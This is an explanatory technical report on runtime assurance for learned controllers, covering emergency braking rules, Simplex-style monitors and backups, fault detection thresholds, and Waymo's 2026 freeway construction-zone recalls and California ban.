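The latest moment at which braking can still prevent a crash depends on speed. With full braking at 8 metres per second squared and no delay, a car approaching a stationary obstacle must start braking 0.6 seconds before it would otherwise hit at 10 metres per second, and 1.7 seconds before at 28 metres per second (about 62 mph). Swerving 2 metres sideways at 5 metres per second squared takes 0.9 seconds at any speed. In town, AEB can therefore wait until the driver no longer has time to swerve. On a motorway, it has to brake while an attentive driver may still be planning to steer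 around the obstacle, so it is more likely to brake unnecessarily.

Braking too late to prevent a collision still makes it less severe. If the car approaching the van at 20 metres per second begins full braking only 15 metres away, it hits the van at 12.6 metres per second, with 60% less kinetic energy than if it had not braked.

False alarms limit how early a designer can set the trigger. Land Line, a US trucking magazine, reports that truck drivers have described AEB reacting to the shadow of an overpass or to guardrails on a curve. In May 2023 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle. Some of these trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane. If a driver following 45 metres behind at 30 metres per second took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked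 as hard as the truck, their vehicle would stop with no gap left.

### The US rule, FMVSS 127

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA adopted in May 2024, would require automatic emergency braking (AEB) on new cars and light trucks. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* sets out the main requirements. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h). It must also brake automatically for an imminent collision with a vehicle at up to 90 mph, though above 62 mph it need not avoid the crash. It must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically for an imminent collision with a pedestrian at up to 45 mph.

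NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. Measuring its actual effect requires comparing otherwise similar cars with and without AEB, and few new cars lack it. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) cites an NHTSA figure that 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. Cars with AEB may still not meet the standard. In preliminary NHTSA tests, 2025 model-year cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

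Those results appear in NHTSA's press release of 24 November 2026, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Despite the title, the extension is still a proposal. After a public comment period, it would move the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032. NHTSA also proposes a procedure to check that an AEB system can detect its own malfunction and alert the driver. Such alerts matter for any fallback, because a driver who does not know that the system has failed may keep relying on it.

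NHTSA argues in its notice, quoted by Land Line, that without the delay manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles in time and would then be barred from selling them. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer, medical and insurance groups, replies that the industry already had more than five years. It finds the delay especially hard to understand while the government is speeding up deployment of automated vehicles, which depend on automatic braking. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the manufacturers' trade group, has challenged the whole rule in court. National Law Review reports that the case has been on hold since February 2025.

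The test results give NHTSA's proposal some support, but they show that developers should not rely on current AEB to catch a learned controller's mistakes at motorway speed or at night.

### A brake trigger with its own sensors

How much safety automatic emergency braking adds to a learned controller depends on how often the two fail together. Suppose the driving system misses one stalled vehicle in 10,000, and the brake trigger misses one in 100. If the failures are independent, both miss one vehicle in a million. But suppose they share a camera, and 30% of the driving system's misses happen because glare has blinded it. The trigger misses all of those vehicles too, along with 1% of the rest, so both miss about 31 vehicles in a million. Perfecting the trigger's software would only reduce this to 30. A separate radar that glare does not affect would address the main cause.

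Shared software has a similar effect. If the driving system and the trigger each have a camera but use the same neural network to recognise obstacles, both may mistake an overturned lorry for part of the background. A trigger that measures distance by radar and applies a simple time-to-collision rule is less likely to make the same mistake. It may recognise fewer kinds of object than the network does, yet add more protection than a trigger that shares the network, because it makes different errors. FMVSS 127 sets performance requirements that a car could meet with either design.

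An independent trigger will sometimes brake needlessly. If it does so once in 10,000 hours, a million cars each driven 300 hours a year will have 30,000 false alarms a year. Braking only when the driving system also detects an obstacle would prevent many of them, but would remove the protection when the driving system misses one. A better compromise is to let the trigger act alone, but only late and on a strong signal.

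The trigger also needs to be able to apply the brakes independently of the driving system. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Even a trigger that nobody can switch off relies on the same tyres as the driving system. If the trigger is set for braking of 8 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 20 metres per second starts to brake 25 metres from a stalled van. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it still hits the van at nearly 16 metres per second.

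## Switching to a backup controller in time

A backup controller is useful only if it takes over while it can still keep the system safe. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, is designed to meet this condition. It was originally meant to let engineers upgrade the software of running industrial and defence systems without risking a failure. Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis written under Sha, describes it as a general way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another. Aerospace engineers call the approach runtime assurance, and the aviation standard ASTM F3269 covers it.

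In Simplex terms, the learned controller is the advanced controller, the backup is the baseline controller, and the monitor is the decision module. The designers prove in advance that the backup keeps the system safe if it takes over in any of a known set of states.

The car in the earlier example is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stalled van, and its control cycle repeats every 0.1 seconds. The sensors measure a distance of 44 metres. The learned controller's command is to hold the speed, and the backup's is to brake fully at 6 metres per second squared. The monitor predicts that the learned command would leave the car 42 metres from the van at the next cycle. Full braking takes effect 0.4 seconds after a measurement, so the backup needs 41.3 metres to stop the car, and the monitor allows the learned command. At the next cycle the car is 42 metres away, and the monitor predicts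 that the learned command would bring it to 40. The backup could not stop the car within 40 metres, so the monitor sends the backup's command to the brakes instead. The car stops 0.7 metres short of the van.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lists three ways to carry out this check. The monitor can simulate one step if the model of the car has no uncertainty, or calculate every state the car might reach in that step if it does. The method that takes the least computation is to skip prediction and add the farthest the car could travel in one cycle to the stopping distance. In the example this adds 2 metres, so the backup takes over at about 43 metres, even if the learned controller is already braking hard.

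### The recoverable set

The states from which the backup can keep the system safe form its recoverable set. Kim, Menon and colleagues define it by two conditions. Starting from any state in the set, the backup must stay within the safety limits for a fixed time, and at the end of that time it must have reached a resting region where it can remain. For the braking car, the resting region is a standstill. If v is the speed, τ the total delay and b the braking rate, the car can recover as long as its distance d from the obstacle satisfies

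d ≥ vτ + v² / 2b.

At 20 metres per second with a delay of 0.4 seconds, the car travels 8 metres before the brakes take effect and another 33 while braking on a dry road. On a wet road where it can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, the braking distance increases to 67 metres.

| Speed | Latest switching distance, braking at 6 m/s² | Latest switching distance, braking at 3 m/s² |
|---|---:|---:|
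| 10 m/s | 12.3 m | 20.7 m |
| 20 m/s | 41.3 m | 74.7 m |
| 30 m/s | 87.0 m | 162.0 m |

In the rain, a monitor tuned for a dry road would still wait until the car was about 41 metres from the van. After the delay, the car would have 33 metres left but need 67 to stop, so it would hit the van at 14 metres per second (51 km/h). A monitor that always assumed a wet road would avoid this, but on a dry road it would brake 33 metres, or 1.7 seconds, earlier than necessary. The monitor therefore needs an estimate of the grip, with a margin for error.

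The recoverable set also limits speed before any obstacle appears. If the sensors can detect the stopped van from 60 metres away, a car travelling faster than 17.8 metres per second on the wet road will already be too close to stop by the time they do, however quickly the monitor reacts.

A monitor that checks only whether the next state is safe can switch to the backup too late. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a three-state example. In the first state, the backup would keep the system where it is, and the learned controller would move it to a second state that is also safe. From the second state, both controllers lead to the third, which is a crash. The monitor allows the first move because the second state is safe, and the backup can then no longer prevent the crash. Looking a few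 steps further ahead does not always work, because the stretch between the last chance to recover and the crash can be longer than the lookahead. In the driving example, that stretch is the last 41 metres before the van.

A monitor that keeps the system inside the recoverable set avoids switching too late. Miller and colleagues compared switching rules in simulations of vehicles and aircraft following a leader. In some simulations, monitors that looked ahead only for unsafe states switched too late to keep the follower within its safety limits.

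For a cooling plant, the recoverable set depends on the temperature, how fast it is rising and how long the backup takes to act. The earlier server hall warms by half a degree a minute towards a 27°C limit, and the backup needs four minutes to start another chiller, so the system must switch to the backup by 25°C. If the hall warms by a full degree a minute, it must switch by 23°C. The recoverable set also depends on the state of the equipment, because many chillers have a timer that blocks a restart for some minutes after a stop. If the learned controller has just stopped the spare chiller and the backup cannot restart it for ten minutes, the latest switching temperature at half a degree a minute is 22°C. A monitor that checks only the air temperature would classify 23°C as safe, although the backup could no longer keep the hall within its limit.

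### What each variant must prove

Before a system with the original Simplex design goes into service, engineers must prove that the backup is safe throughout the recoverable set. The proof is easy for a car braking in a straight line. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) points out that engineers can calculate a backup and a switching rule together if the equations of motion and the limits are linear, but have no direct method for nonlinear systems. A car braking and steering at the limit of its grip is a nonlinear system.

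Mehmood and colleagues check the backup's plans while the system runs, so nobody has to verify the backup in advance. In each cycle, the learned controller proposes a command, and the backup builds a sequence that begins with that command and ends in a safe state. For the car, the sequence might be "hold the speed for 0.1 seconds, then brake to a standstill and stay there". The monitor simulates the sequence, or calculates all its possible outcomes if the model includes uncertainty. If the sequence is safe, the monitor stores it and carries out the first command. If the sequence is unsafe, or the calculation takes too long, the monitor discards it and continues with the stored sequence. At 42 metres from the van, the new sequence would fail the check, so the monitor would carry out the next command in the stored sequence, which is to brake.

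The system therefore stays safe even if both controllers produce nonsense, as long as it starts with one safe sequence and the checking program and its model are correct. In a simulation of 15 F-16 aircraft crossing a circle, neural networks caused a collision when they flew without the checks, but the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart when the checks were used. Miller and colleagues consider the method safe only if the backup can recover from every safe state. Mehmood and colleagues' proof does not need that condition, because they count a sequence as safe only if the system would stay within its limits with the last command repeated forever. Checking only the next few seconds would remove this protection.

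Model predictive shielding also simulates the backup during operation. At each update, it checks whether the backup could still reach its resting region if the learned controller acted for one more interval. If so, the learned controller continues; otherwise, the backup takes over. Gatekeeper, a later method, runs the same test for many switching times, up to a fixed horizon, and lets the learned controller continue if the backup would work from at least one of them.

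The difference matters when the backup is temporarily unavailable. Suppose the backup manoeuvre is to pull onto the shoulder, and the car is approaching a 100-metre bridge without a shoulder. At 20 metres per second, crossing takes five seconds. Model predictive shielding pulls the car over before the bridge, because the car could no longer pull over one interval later. Gatekeeper with a six-second horizon lets the car cross, because it can pull over on the far side within that time. If the bridge is 300 metres long, crossing takes 15 seconds, which exceeds the horizon, so gatekeeper also pulls the car over before the bridge.

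During those five seconds on the bridge, safety depends on the learned controller driving as the simulation predicted. This is hard to ensure with a neural network, because its commands depend on camera images that have not been taken yet. One solution is for the network to output a planned path that a simple, predictable controller then follows.

A backup control barrier function corrects the learned command gradually instead of switching to the backup. It applies the barrier condition to the smallest safety margin along the backup's predicted path. For the car, this margin is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. At 51.3 metres from the van, the margin is 10 metres. If the filter allows the margin to shrink by at most 10% per cycle, it can shrink by 1 metre in the next 0.1 seconds. Holding speed would shrink it by 2 metres, so the filter brakes at about 2.7 metres per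 second squared. Simplex would not intervene until the car was 42 metres from the van, and would then brake at 6 metres per second squared.

| Method | Check at each update | What the developer must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Would the next state be in the recoverable set? | The backup is safe from every state in a set calculated in advance |
| Neural Simplex | Same as Simplex | As for Simplex, and the conditions for taking over and handing back never hold together |
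| Black-Box Simplex | Is the proposed sequence of commands safe indefinitely? | The checking program is correct, and the system starts with a safe sequence |
| Model predictive shielding | Could the backup reach its resting region after one more interval of learned control? | The backup can stay in that region once it arrives |
| Gatekeeper | Could it do so from any switching time within the horizon? | As for shielding, with a reliable prediction of the learned controller until the switch |
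| Backup control barrier function | Does the command use up the backup's margin slowly enough? | As for shielding, with a way to calculate how a command changes the backup's path |

All six methods need an accurate model of the car or plant and correct measurements of its state. Black-Box Simplex requires the least proof in advance but the most computation on board. For a car whose only backup is to brake in its lane, the original Simplex check is a single line of arithmetic. The newer methods add little in that case, but they become worthwhile when the backup has to steer through traffic.

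### Judging the learned controller by its backup

In their 2026 review, Kim, Menon and colleagues identify a weakness shared by these filters, which they call "safety evaluation on backup". The filter checks whether the backup manoeuvre would work, not whether the learned controller's own plan is safe, so it may intervene because the backup would fail even when the learned controller's plan is safe.

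They demonstrated this in a simulation of a five-lane road. The car was in a clear lane, another vehicle was moving in the lane next to it, and the backup manoeuvre was to move to an empty lane farther across. Driving straight on was safe throughout, but model predictive shielding left the main controller alone only 67.5% of the time and the backup control barrier function only 60.8%, and both made unnecessary lane changes. Gatekeeper never intervened. The main controller was a conventional planner, but the filters would treat a neural network the same way.

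In a second simulation, a robot had to pass along a corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor swept through it at twice the robot's top speed. The backup was to retreat into a side pocket. With model predictive shielding or the backup control barrier function, the robot retreated every time the obstacle approached and never reached its goal. With Gatekeeper, the robot waited for one pass and then continued. The main controller was in charge 87.5% of the time with Gatekeeper, compared with 55.3% and 28.8% with the other two methods. Testing the switching times in parallel cut Gatekeeper's average computation time from 10.9 to 1.3 milliseconds.

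These results are averages over only five trials per scenario. Kim, Menon and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts the main controller in every state where model predictive shielding does, as long as gatekeeper's horizon covers at least one update. With a short horizon or widely spaced switching times, the two methods behave almost identically. Gatekeeper still relies on one backup, and a poor backup shrinks the recoverable set for all three methods.

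Kim, Okamoto and colleagues respond by giving the filter several backups and adding the main controller to the list, so that the filter evaluates the main controller's plan directly. They tested this on a simulated three-lane road with a patch of black ice that had a quarter of the normal grip. One or two obstacles stood on the patch, and the car had no information about the ice until it got there. The table shows how often each single-backup filter failed in 100 trials at 10 metres per second, meaning that the car crashed or the filter found no permitted command. The last column is for a policy control barrier function, which builds its limit from a short simulation of one fallback and does not require a resting region.

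| Single backup | Model predictive shielding | Gatekeeper | Backup control barrier function | Policy control barrier function |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Brake | 78% | 78% | 62% | 78% |
| Change lane to the left | 73% | 76% | 34% | 30% |
| Change lane to the right | 80% | 82% | 35% | 14% |

Kim, Okamoto and colleagues' filter had no failures when braking, both lane changes and the main controller were all available. An older filter with several backups also had no failures, but it took an average of 494 milliseconds per step on a laptop, compared with 6 milliseconds for the new one. The main controller updated every 50 milliseconds, so the older filter would be far too slow for a real car without much faster hardware.

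The way the filter chose among its backups also mattered. A version of the new filter that always chose the backup requiring the smallest immediate correction failed in 34% of the trials. In a simulated hospital corridor, where a robot had to move into a side room to let stretchers pass, this version succeeded in 1 of 100 cases and the older filter in none. With both, the robot tended to continue along its route until it was too late to leave it. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues instead choose the backup that leaves the widest range of permitted commands, and their robot succeeded in 86 cases. Gatekeeper, with a single backup, succeeded in 14.

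The researchers designed the tests to be hard on single backups by changing conditions after verifying the manoeuvres, so the results do not show that a verified backup fails when its assumptions hold. The new filter has a weaker guarantee because it simulates each fallback for only a few seconds (3 on the icy road) and does not prove what happens afterwards. A stronger guarantee requires verified backups and unchanging conditions. The hardware tests used a small rover among three pedestrians and a drone avoiding virtual obstacles, so the evidence for cars comes from simulation. That evidence supports giving a car at least one steering manoeuvre besides braking, because ice that removes most of the braking force may still leave enough grip to change lanes.

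Miller and colleagues address the same over-caution by training the switching rule. In a variation of their three-state example, the learned controller can return safely from the second state, but the backup would crash there. The learned controller could safely move back and forth forever, but a monitor based on the recoverable set would always block it. They train their rule by trial and error, with a reward of 1 for each step under the learned controller and a penalty for a safety violation that outweighs any possible gain. With their settings, the penalty for a 400-step run is about 1,500.

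Miller and colleagues prove that the best rule under this scheme is safe whenever a safe rule exists. In their simulations, the trained rule caused no violations and often used the learned controller over 50% more than the lookahead monitors did, although in two of the harder scenarios a lookahead monitor used it more. But the proof applies to the best possible rule, which training may not find, and they chose among the trained networks by testing them. This approach replaces the simplest part of Simplex with another neural network that is judged safe by testing, which is hard to justify in a car.

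### Handing control back

In the original Simplex design, the advanced controller stayed off after a failure until a person switched it back on. This suits a cooling plant, where an operator can investigate while fixed rules run the chillers. It is less suitable for a car, which would stop on the road after a single false alarm.

Returning control automatically to the learned controller needs a stricter condition than switching to the backup. If both switches use the same threshold, the backup brakes until the car is just inside the recoverable set, the learned controller accelerates out of it, and control can alternate several times a second. The safety proof still holds, but the ride is jerky and the drivers behind cannot tell what the car is doing. In a cooling plant, such rapid switching would wear out the compressors.

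Phan and colleagues prevent frequent switching between the controllers in two ways. The monitor can simulate the learned controller for a number of steps and return control only if no new takeover would occur in that time. Alternatively, it can require a wider margin for the return than for the takeover. They used the second method for a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second. At full speed, the backup takes over when an obstacle is about 0.41 metres away, and the learned controller returns only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. They found that the exact size of the margin made little difference.

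A learned controller that regains control unchanged may repeat the mistake that triggered the switch. In Phan and colleagues' design, Neural Simplex, the controller therefore keeps proposing commands while the backup is in charge. The system simulates the effects of these commands without carrying them out, and uses the results to retrain the controller's neural network. The rover needed its backup in 456 of 10,000 runs, which provided about 71,000 updates. Phan and colleagues then ran the network alone from 1,000 starting points, before and after retraining. Retraining reduced the number of runs in which the network proposed an unrecoverable command from 100 to 8, and raised the number in which it reached its target from 865 to 970. Eight failures in 1,000 runs is still far too many to use the network without a backup.

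How rejected commands are handled during training also affects whether a controller learns to avoid them. In a separate test with a simulated inverted pendulum, Phan and colleagues first replaced each rejected command in the training data with the backup's command. The resulting controllers proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs. When the training data instead kept the rejected command and attached a large penalty, the controllers proposed no unrecoverable commands. The first result resembles Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' finding that a drone controller trained with a filter performed badly without it. In both cases, training did little to discourage bad commands because it did not expose the network to their consequences.

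The handover can also cause a jolt. Suppose the learned controller holds a chilled-water valve at 60% while the backup, an ordinary feedback controller, runs idle. The backup's command is usually the sum of a term proportional to the present temperature error and a term that accumulates past errors. The accumulated term keeps growing while the backup's commands have no effect, so the backup may command 100% as soon as it takes over. Control engineers avoid this with bumpless transfer, which sets the accumulated term so that the backup's first command equals the last one applied. If the backup adds 10 points per degree of error and the hall is 1.5°C too warm, the proportional term is 15. Setting the accumulated term to 45 makes the first command 60%, and the backup adjusts the valve from there.

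In a car, a smooth transfer increases the stopping distance. If the backup takes 0.6 seconds to build up to full braking instead of applying it at once, the car travels another 5.9 metres before it stops, so the latest switching distance on the dry road rises from 41.3 to 47.2 metres. A designer can choose gentle braking for early interventions and abrupt braking for late ones, but the monitor has to calculate the recoverable set for the braking the car will use. The backup must also start from the current steering angle, since a sudden change in steering could make the car skid.

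### An end-to-end model with a conventional driving stack

As of 2026, the Mercedes-Benz CLA is a production car that pairs a learned controller with a conventional one. NVIDIA, which supplies the car's DRIVE AV driving software, calls this a "dual-stack architecture". One stack is an end-to-end model, a neural network trained to drive directly from sensor data. The other is a classical safety stack that runs in parallel and, according to the company, provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. NVIDIA markets the system as "Level 2++", a level that does not exist in SAE's taxonomy. The driver remains the final fallback, as at Level 2.

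NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes the company's broader driving platform as pairing Alpamayo, its AI driving model, with "independent safety checks". Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that NVIDIA chief executive Jensen Huang listed a "policy and safety evaluator" and classical driving tools among the parts of the full stack. The evaluator's name suggests a role like that of the Simplex monitor.

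This arrangement uses a larger backup than Simplex does. A conventional stack that can plan a route through traffic is too large to verify as completely as a routine that only brakes, but it may be able to keep driving after the neural network fails. Choosing between the stacks is also harder, because both plans may be safe, as when one stack would pass a cyclist and the other would wait behind. An evaluator that always chose the slower plan would lose much of the benefit of the learned model.

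NVIDIA cites outside assessments, but none is an independent test of the switch between the two stacks. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, gave the CLA a top award for the safety of the whole car. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, has certified NVIDIA's development processes. NVIDIA also offers customers an inspection lab where they can check that their products work safely with its safety system. ANAB, a US accreditation body, has accredited the lab, but the lab belongs to NVIDIA. An independent test of the switch would have to measure how often the end-to-end model proposes something dangerous, how often the evaluator detects it, and whether the classical stack still has enough distance to act, including on a wet road.

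## What the monitor can and cannot detect

A backup controller that can stop a car within 41 metres helps only if the monitor activates it. Every calculation of the recoverable set starts from an estimate of the system's state, such as the distance to a stalled van. The monitor needs a signal that the estimate, or the controller that uses it, has gone wrong.

### Signals from the hardware

Many devices test themselves and send a fault code when they find a problem. An industrial temperature sensor, for example, often transmits its reading as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, so a current of zero means a broken wire rather than a cold room. Fault codes cover only the faults the designer anticipated. A thermometer that has drifted by two degrees still sends a valid current, and a camera with mud on its lens may pass every electrical test. Brief dips in supply voltage also cause some false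 alarms, so designers often make the system wait for a code to persist before acting on it.

A crashed computer cannot send a fault code, so engineers program the computer to send a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals while it is running. A separate timer raises the alarm when the messages stop. If a heartbeat is due every 0.1 seconds and the timer allows three misses, a car at 20 metres per second travels about 6 metres before the alarm. A stricter timer shortens this distance, but a short network delay can then trigger a handover. A heartbeat shows only that the program sending it is running, so the timer cannot detect a neural network that keeps running but produces nonsense.

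Comparing two sensors can expose faults that neither reports. If two thermometers in a server hall differ widely, at least one is wrong, and a third can show which. Small differences are normal, so the alarm needs a threshold. Suppose each thermometer has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3°C. If the monitor compares them every five minutes and raises the alarm at a difference of 1°C, chance alone will cause about five false alarms a day. Requiring two large differences in a row reduces this to one every ten days, but adds five minutes to the response, during which a hall warming by half a degree a minute gains 2.5°C.

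Agreement between two sensors is weak evidence that they are right if the same fault can affect both, as with the brake trigger that shared a camera with the driving system. Two thermometers in the cold air from one vent will agree even while the far end of the hall overheats, so comparing thermometers at opposite ends is more informative. Similarly, Wang and colleagues point out that when a single learned model both proposes and evaluates actions, both functions can fail together because they share data and an internal representation. A monitor that relies on the controller's own list of detected objects has this weakness, because it will also miss any pedestrian who is not on the list.

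### Uncertainty, unfamiliar inputs and the operational design domain

Neural networks can also measure their own uncertainty. A network that classifies objects gives each answer a score, and developers sometimes train several networks for the same task and measure how far their answers differ. These measures help with borderline cases, such as a shape at dusk that could be a bin or a child. They fail when a network gives a wrong answer a high score, and networks trained on the same recordings may all make the same mistake. Wang and colleagues describe a deeper problem, which is that a model may treat two situations as equivalent because they predict the same reward, even though different actions are safe in each. A measure of uncertainty based on that model's internal state cannot reveal the difference.

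Although high uncertainty is a good reason for caution, low uncertainty is a poor reason to relax a safety check. Wan and colleagues give the example of a rule that skips the check whenever the controller reports high confidence. Such a rule would never check a faulty controller that always reports high confidence.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs measures how far the current data are from the training data. It can flag a camera image full of blowing snow, or a cooling plant running in hotter weather than any in its records. It will also flag a bus with an unusual advertisement, which is new but harmless. Missing a hazard because it looks familiar is more dangerous. Traffic cones are common in driving data, so the detector may not flag a row of them even when they close the lane.

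Checks on the operational design domain compare measurable conditions with fixed limits. A car can look up the road type on a map and measure its own speed and the rainfall, and a cooling plant can measure the outdoor temperature. These checks are simple to verify, but they depend on current information. If a road crew closes a lane, the lane may fall outside the car's domain while the map still shows it as open. If the map still lists the closure after the lane reopens, the check raises a false alarm.

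### The trade between missed and false alarms

Most of these signals vary continuously, so someone has to choose the level at which the monitor reacts. Suppose a monitor combines its signals into a score for whether the lane ahead is closed. The score averages 0 in open lanes with stray cones or parked work vans and 3 in closed lanes, and in both cases it is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. In one month, a fleet encounters 100 closed lanes and 100,000 of these open ones. The figures are invented, but rare dangers are typically far outnumbered by harmless situations that resemble them.

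| Alarm threshold | Closed lanes missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 | 15,866 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 16 | 2,275 | 3.6% |
| 3 | 50 | 135 | 27% |

Even at a threshold of 3, when the monitor misses half the closed lanes, most alarms are false because open lanes are much more common than closed ones. Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 adds about 63 false alarms for each extra closure detected, and lowering it from 2 to 1 adds 1,000 for each extra closure.

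Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the car does after an alarm. As in the example of the braking trucks, an emergency stop from 30 metres per second can use up a 45-metre gap to the driver behind, and many drivers follow more closely than that. The braking also throws the car's occupants against their seat belts. A thousand such stops would be a lot of risk to accept for detecting one more closed lane.

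If the car instead slows gently to 24 metres per second, the gap shrinks by only 9 metres. The car's braking distance, at 6 metres per second squared, falls from 75 to 48 metres, which helps if the alarm is genuine. A designer can therefore set a low threshold for slowing down and a higher one for stopping. In a cooling plant, a false alarm usually wastes only some electricity, because the building management system can run the equipment until the learned controller is switched back on. The threshold can be lower there, though an operator who has investigated twenty false alarms may ignore the next one.

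Better measurements reduce both kinds of error. If an additional sensor raises the average score in closed lanes from 3 to 4, a monitor with a threshold of 2 misses two closures instead of 16, with no more false alarms.

### The limit under partial observation

No monitor can reduce the two errors beyond a certain point without better measurements. Wan and colleagues prove this for a verification gate, a monitor that approves or rejects each proposed command. Their 2026 paper is marked "Draft v0.5", so its results are provisional.

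The proof considers two possible states of the world and a command that is safe in only one of them. For the car, the command is to hold its speed, which is safe if the lane is open and unsafe if it is closed. Let α be the highest acceptable probability that the gate approves an unsafe command when the lane is closed, and β the probability that it rejects "hold speed" when the lane is open. The quantity δ measures how well the sensors distinguish the two states. It is the largest difference between the states in the probability of any result a test on the measurements could give. It is 0 if the measurements look the same in both states and 1 if they never overlap. Then

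α + β + δ ≥ 1.

In a closed lane, the gate approves "hold speed" with probability at most α. Measurements from an open lane can raise that probability by at most δ. The gate approves the command in an open lane with probability 1 − β, so 1 − β ≤ α + δ.

With the scores in the table, δ is 0.87, so the rates of missed and false alarms add up to at least 13% at any threshold. If darkness and spray reduce δ to 0.3, a gate that approves "hold speed" in at most 1% of closed lanes, where it is unsafe, must reject it in at least 69% of open ones. If the measurements are identical in both states, the gate must reject the command at least 99% of the time, and taking more of the same measurements does not help.

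Wan and colleagues describe three ways to keep a car safe when its sensors cannot tell which of two states it is in. The designer can exclude the ambiguous situation, for example by keeping the car off roads where lanes close without notice. The gate can approve only commands that are safe in both states, such as slowing down early enough to stop before the cones. If no such command exists, the fallback has to take over.

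The same paper sets out when engineers can rely on a gate's approval whatever controller stands behind it. At each step, the gate calculates a range of states that the measurements cannot rule out, and approves only commands that are safe in all of them. The probability of a safety violation is then at most

Γ + Σε + η.

Γ is the probability that the true state ever falls outside the calculated range. At each step, ε is the probability that the gate approves a command that is unsafe for at least one state in the range, and Σε is the total over all steps. The last term, η, is the risk remaining in the design-stage proofs, including the proof that the fallback works. The bound holds even if the controller has perfect information about the true state and deliberately picks the worst approved command. Engineers could replace the controller during a journey without changing the bound.

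The ε terms add up quickly. If a gate tests commands by random sampling and errs once in a million checks, running ten checks a second contributes up to 3.6% to the statistical risk over an hour. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed calculation that applies the rule exactly, which makes ε zero and leaves the state estimate as the only source of that risk.

The proof mostly adds up the ways the gate can fail, so its result depends on its assumptions. The controller must have no other route to the actuators, as noted earlier, and the design-stage proofs and the calculated range of states must hold for every possible controller. Error figures collected while one neural network was driving may not apply to its replacement, which may take the car into different situations. The range must also cover all the measurements at once. If 13 independent measurements each have a range that is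 correct 95% of the time, all 13 are correct only 51% of the time. The proof covers a single gate, so a car with separate gates for steering and braking would need a new analysis.

These conditions are realistic for a thermometer with a known maximum error. They are much harder to meet for a camera, because the range of possible states would have to include a pedestrian whom the network failed to detect. The paper reports no experiments and does not specify how to calculate which commands are safe in each state.

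### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

Waymo, owned by Alphabet, operates taxis with no driver on board. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the taxis began using freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. Within six months, some were driving into construction zones.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the early cases. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered active construction lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. Elliot Slade, a passenger in San Francisco that month,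 described construction signs, lights and police in the distance as his car sped up. CBS News reports that police chased the car, which eventually left the highway.

On 8 June, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The filing says that the driving system failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A better detector would help if the system missed the cones, but not if it detected them and drove into the zone to avoid a hazard it ranked higher. The filing does not identify the other hazards or say which fault affected each of the seven cars.

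The June software update addressed both. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Slowing down is a mild response to an uncertain signal. Waymo also got better at identifying planned closures and made remote assistance staff better able to help a car that had entered one. Waymo said in its filing that it began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, and Holt (2026) reported the return on 29 July in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

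*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight further closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles making a traffic break, in which a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes with its lights on to hold back the traffic behind it (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

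Also on 6 November, Waymo made a change intended to keep its cars away from closed lanes. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, calls it a software update, while *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, describes it as a narrower operating scope. Three days later, three more cars entered freeway lanes that cones marked as closed.

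On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on the state's freeways. It called the repeated incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety" because workers and equipment were in the construction zones, and noted that the latest incidents came after Waymo's corrective measures. The order stands until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the DMV to resume freeway driving. The company suspended freeway rides in every market on the day of the order but continued tests with trained staff behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

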